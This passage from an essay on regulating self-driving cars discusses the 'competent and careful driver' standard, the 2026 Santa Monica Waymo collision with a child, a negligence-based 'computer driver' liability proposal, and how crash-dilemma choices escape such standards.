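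Under the new UN rules, manufacturers don't have to use any particular model. The draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) treats the competent and careful driver as a general comparator. Each manufacturer explains how it has defined and applied the idea, taking national differences into account. A British proposal listed in the same document distinguishes approaches based on a reference driver from approaches based on behaviour. In the first, a company compares its car's performance with a human's. In the second, it could list what careful drivers do, such as slowing down near children, and show that its car does the same. The guidance wouldn't presume that either is better. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date for the guidance.

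The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that a comparison with a competent and careful driver has no measurable baseline, and it would prefer specific scenarios with specific scores. Car makers have an interest in a test they know how to pass, but the complaint is fair. If each company defines the careful driver for itself, two companies can both report that they outperform that driver and mean different things. But if the test is fixed, a company can tune its software to the scenarios in it and do worse in others. Letting companies argue their case is probably sensible while the science is young, provided that the authority is willing to reject a benchmark that is too easy.

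### A child in Santa Monica

The Santa Monica collision of 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo robotaxi struck a child, shows how much depends on the benchmark. The car, which had no safety driver, was passing near Grant Elementary School during drop-off when the child ran into the road from behind a tall SUV. According to Waymo's statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, the car braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. The child had minor injuries, stood up and walked to the pavement.

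Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so the comparison is

$$\left(\frac{6}{14}\right)^2 \approx 0.18$$

Waymo's car hit the child with about 18 per cent of the energy that the modelled human's car would have had. If the model is right, this is a large benefit from a small difference in timing. On a dry road, with both cars braking at 8 metres per second squared, the human's brakes would have had to take effect only about a quarter of a second later than Waymo's to produce that difference in energy.

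Waymo's benchmark is also demanding in one respect. It models a human driver who is never drunk or tired and always watches the road. In 2022, the company's researchers tested the model in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in the role of the driver responding to someone else's mistake. The model prevented 62.5 per cent of the collisions, and Waymo's software prevented 75 per cent. Real drivers had crashed in all of these cases, so the model sets a considerably higher standard than the drivers who share the road with Waymo's cars.

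But the comparison in Santa Monica starts with both cars doing 17 mph. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into whether the Waymo had been cautious enough for a street beside a school at that time of day. The agency noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver might have seen all this and slowed down before the child appeared. A model of the last second or two can't show whether he would have, because it starts him at the Waymo's speed.

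A rough calculation suggests that a slightly slower approach could have prevented the collision. If the human driver's brakes take effect one second after the child appears, the child must have appeared about 8.8 metres ahead for him to hit the child at 14 mph. Had he been driving at 14 mph instead of 17, he would have needed about 8.7 metres to stop. An ordinary attentive person who had slowed by 3 mph might therefore just have missed the child that the quicker computer hit. Because the Waymo reacts faster, it would have needed to slow only to about 16 mph to avoid the collision.

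These margins are much too small to prove anything about the real crash. Waymo's speeds are approximate, and the child was moving, so a slower car would have reached the child at a different moment. But the calculation shows that at low speeds, how a car approaches can matter as much as how it reacts. A company can leave out the part of the drive in which its car was least careful by choosing where the comparison begins.

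Opening an investigation doesn't mean the agency has found fault, and the facts reported at the time don't settle whether 17 mph was too fast. Waymo could reply that many careful parents drive past schools at that speed. Answering the agency's question would require a study of how careful drivers behave on similar streets with parked cars and a crossing guard.

Regulators have begun to look for measures that cover ordinary driving as well as emergencies. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) lists work by the European Commission on American records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Time to collision scored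 0.832. Neither measure would have detected a problem in Santa Monica until the child ran out. A measure for that street would have to compare the car's speed with how much of the road was visible past the SUV.

A self-driving car can react quickly and still fail to understand what is happening. The Los Angeles Times reports that in 2025 a Waymo in San Francisco killed KitKat, a well-known neighbourhood cat. The car pulled away after the cat had been under it for several seconds, while a woman crouched beside it trying to lure the cat out. Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. A careful driver would not have needed fast reflexes to see the woman and wait.

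### Judging the computer like a driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, would let courts make this judgement. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that legislatures recognise a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human one. If the computer drove in a way that would be negligent for a person, the law would treat it as negligent and the manufacturer would have to pay.

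Under American law, an injured person can already sue a manufacturer for selling a defective product. But to show that software was defective, her lawyers may need experts to examine it and explain how the company could have designed it better. This is expensive, and if a neural network drives the car, even the experts may not find the reason for the crash. Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, she would only have to show how the car drove, for example that it ran a red light and hit her, without explaining why.

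The proposal would also stop a company from relying on its average record. A human driver with thirty years of clean driving is still liable if he runs a red light and injures someone. Likewise, a fleet that crashes less often than human drivers could still be negligent on one occasion. A regulator could use the fleet's statistics to help decide whether to allow it on the road, but they wouldn't determine the outcome of the injured person's claim.

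Negligence law suits the Santa Monica collision well, because a court can consider the whole approach to the school. American lawyers often express the test with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by its size $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

Driving 200 metres past the school at 14 mph instead of 17 takes about six seconds longer. A jury might well consider that a small burden when children are walking between parked cars. The company could answer that the delays would add up if its taxis slowed down for every parked car in the city. The jury would then have to decide how unusual this street was, a question that jurors who drive can understand.

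A human standard may be too lenient for a machine. Laser scanners can detect a person in the dark at a distance where a careful human would see nothing, and it would be odd to excuse a car for hitting someone its sensors had detected. Negligence law partly addresses this, since courts generally expect people with unusual skill or knowledge to use it. A court could likewise expect a car to act on what it has detected, even if no human driver would have noticed it.

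The proposal is much less helpful in a crash dilemma. When a driver faces a sudden emergency that she didn't create, many American courts ask whether she acted as a reasonable person might have in that emergency. A reasonable person with one second to act might do almost anything. If Helen were steering, a jury could easily find that she wasn't negligent in hitting the child, and could also find that she wasn't negligent towards a passenger if she hit the wall instead.

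Under Widen and Koopman's approach, it is hard to say whether a computer driver should get the same allowance as a human driver who has no time to think. Giving it that allowance would excuse the car for a choice that its engineers had plenty of time to make. Refusing the allowance would mean asking what a careful driver would do with unlimited time to think. Negligence law has no settled answer to that question, because no driver has ever been in that position.

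### Two careful drivers in the tunnel

In Helen's case, the standard mainly applies to how the car drives before the child falls. A careful driver slows down if someone might step into the road, and drives slowly enough to stop within the distance he can see. If Helen's car approached the tunnel at 100 km/h when a child could appear 30 metres ahead, its manufacturer would struggle to defend that speed in a safety case. Once the child is in the road, the car must also brake or steer promptly and competently. A car that detected the child late, or skidded because it braked badly, would fall below the standard whether it was designed to protect Helen or the child.

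Two drivers can meet these demands equally well and still act differently in a crash. Suppose each is approaching at the same sensible speed when, through no fault of the driver, a child falls into the road too close for the car to stop. One driver brakes in a straight line and hits the child, while the other steers into a wall and dies. Both were equally skilled and attentive. They acted differently because one was willing to give up more for a stranger, and the competent and careful driver standard does not specify how much a driver should be willing to give up.

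A regulator could try to find out what a competent and careful driver would choose by studying what careful people do in such crashes. Crash records contain very few cases, and in most of them the driver probably reacted before choosing anything. Simulator experiments offer more data, but some of Bergmann's participants always sacrificed themselves by driving into a chasm and others always saved themselves. There is no reason to think either group drove more carefully.

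Comparing safety records would not reveal the difference either. Crash dilemmas are so rare that two manufacturers with opposite crash rules could have nearly identical records, and both could be far safer than any human driver. The authority would have to ask each company which rule it had chosen.

American regulators don't seem likely to ask about ethics soon. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance on automated driving. The possible chapters listed by GlobalAutoRegs include safety cases, remote assistance, roadworks and behaviour after a crash, but none is about ethics.
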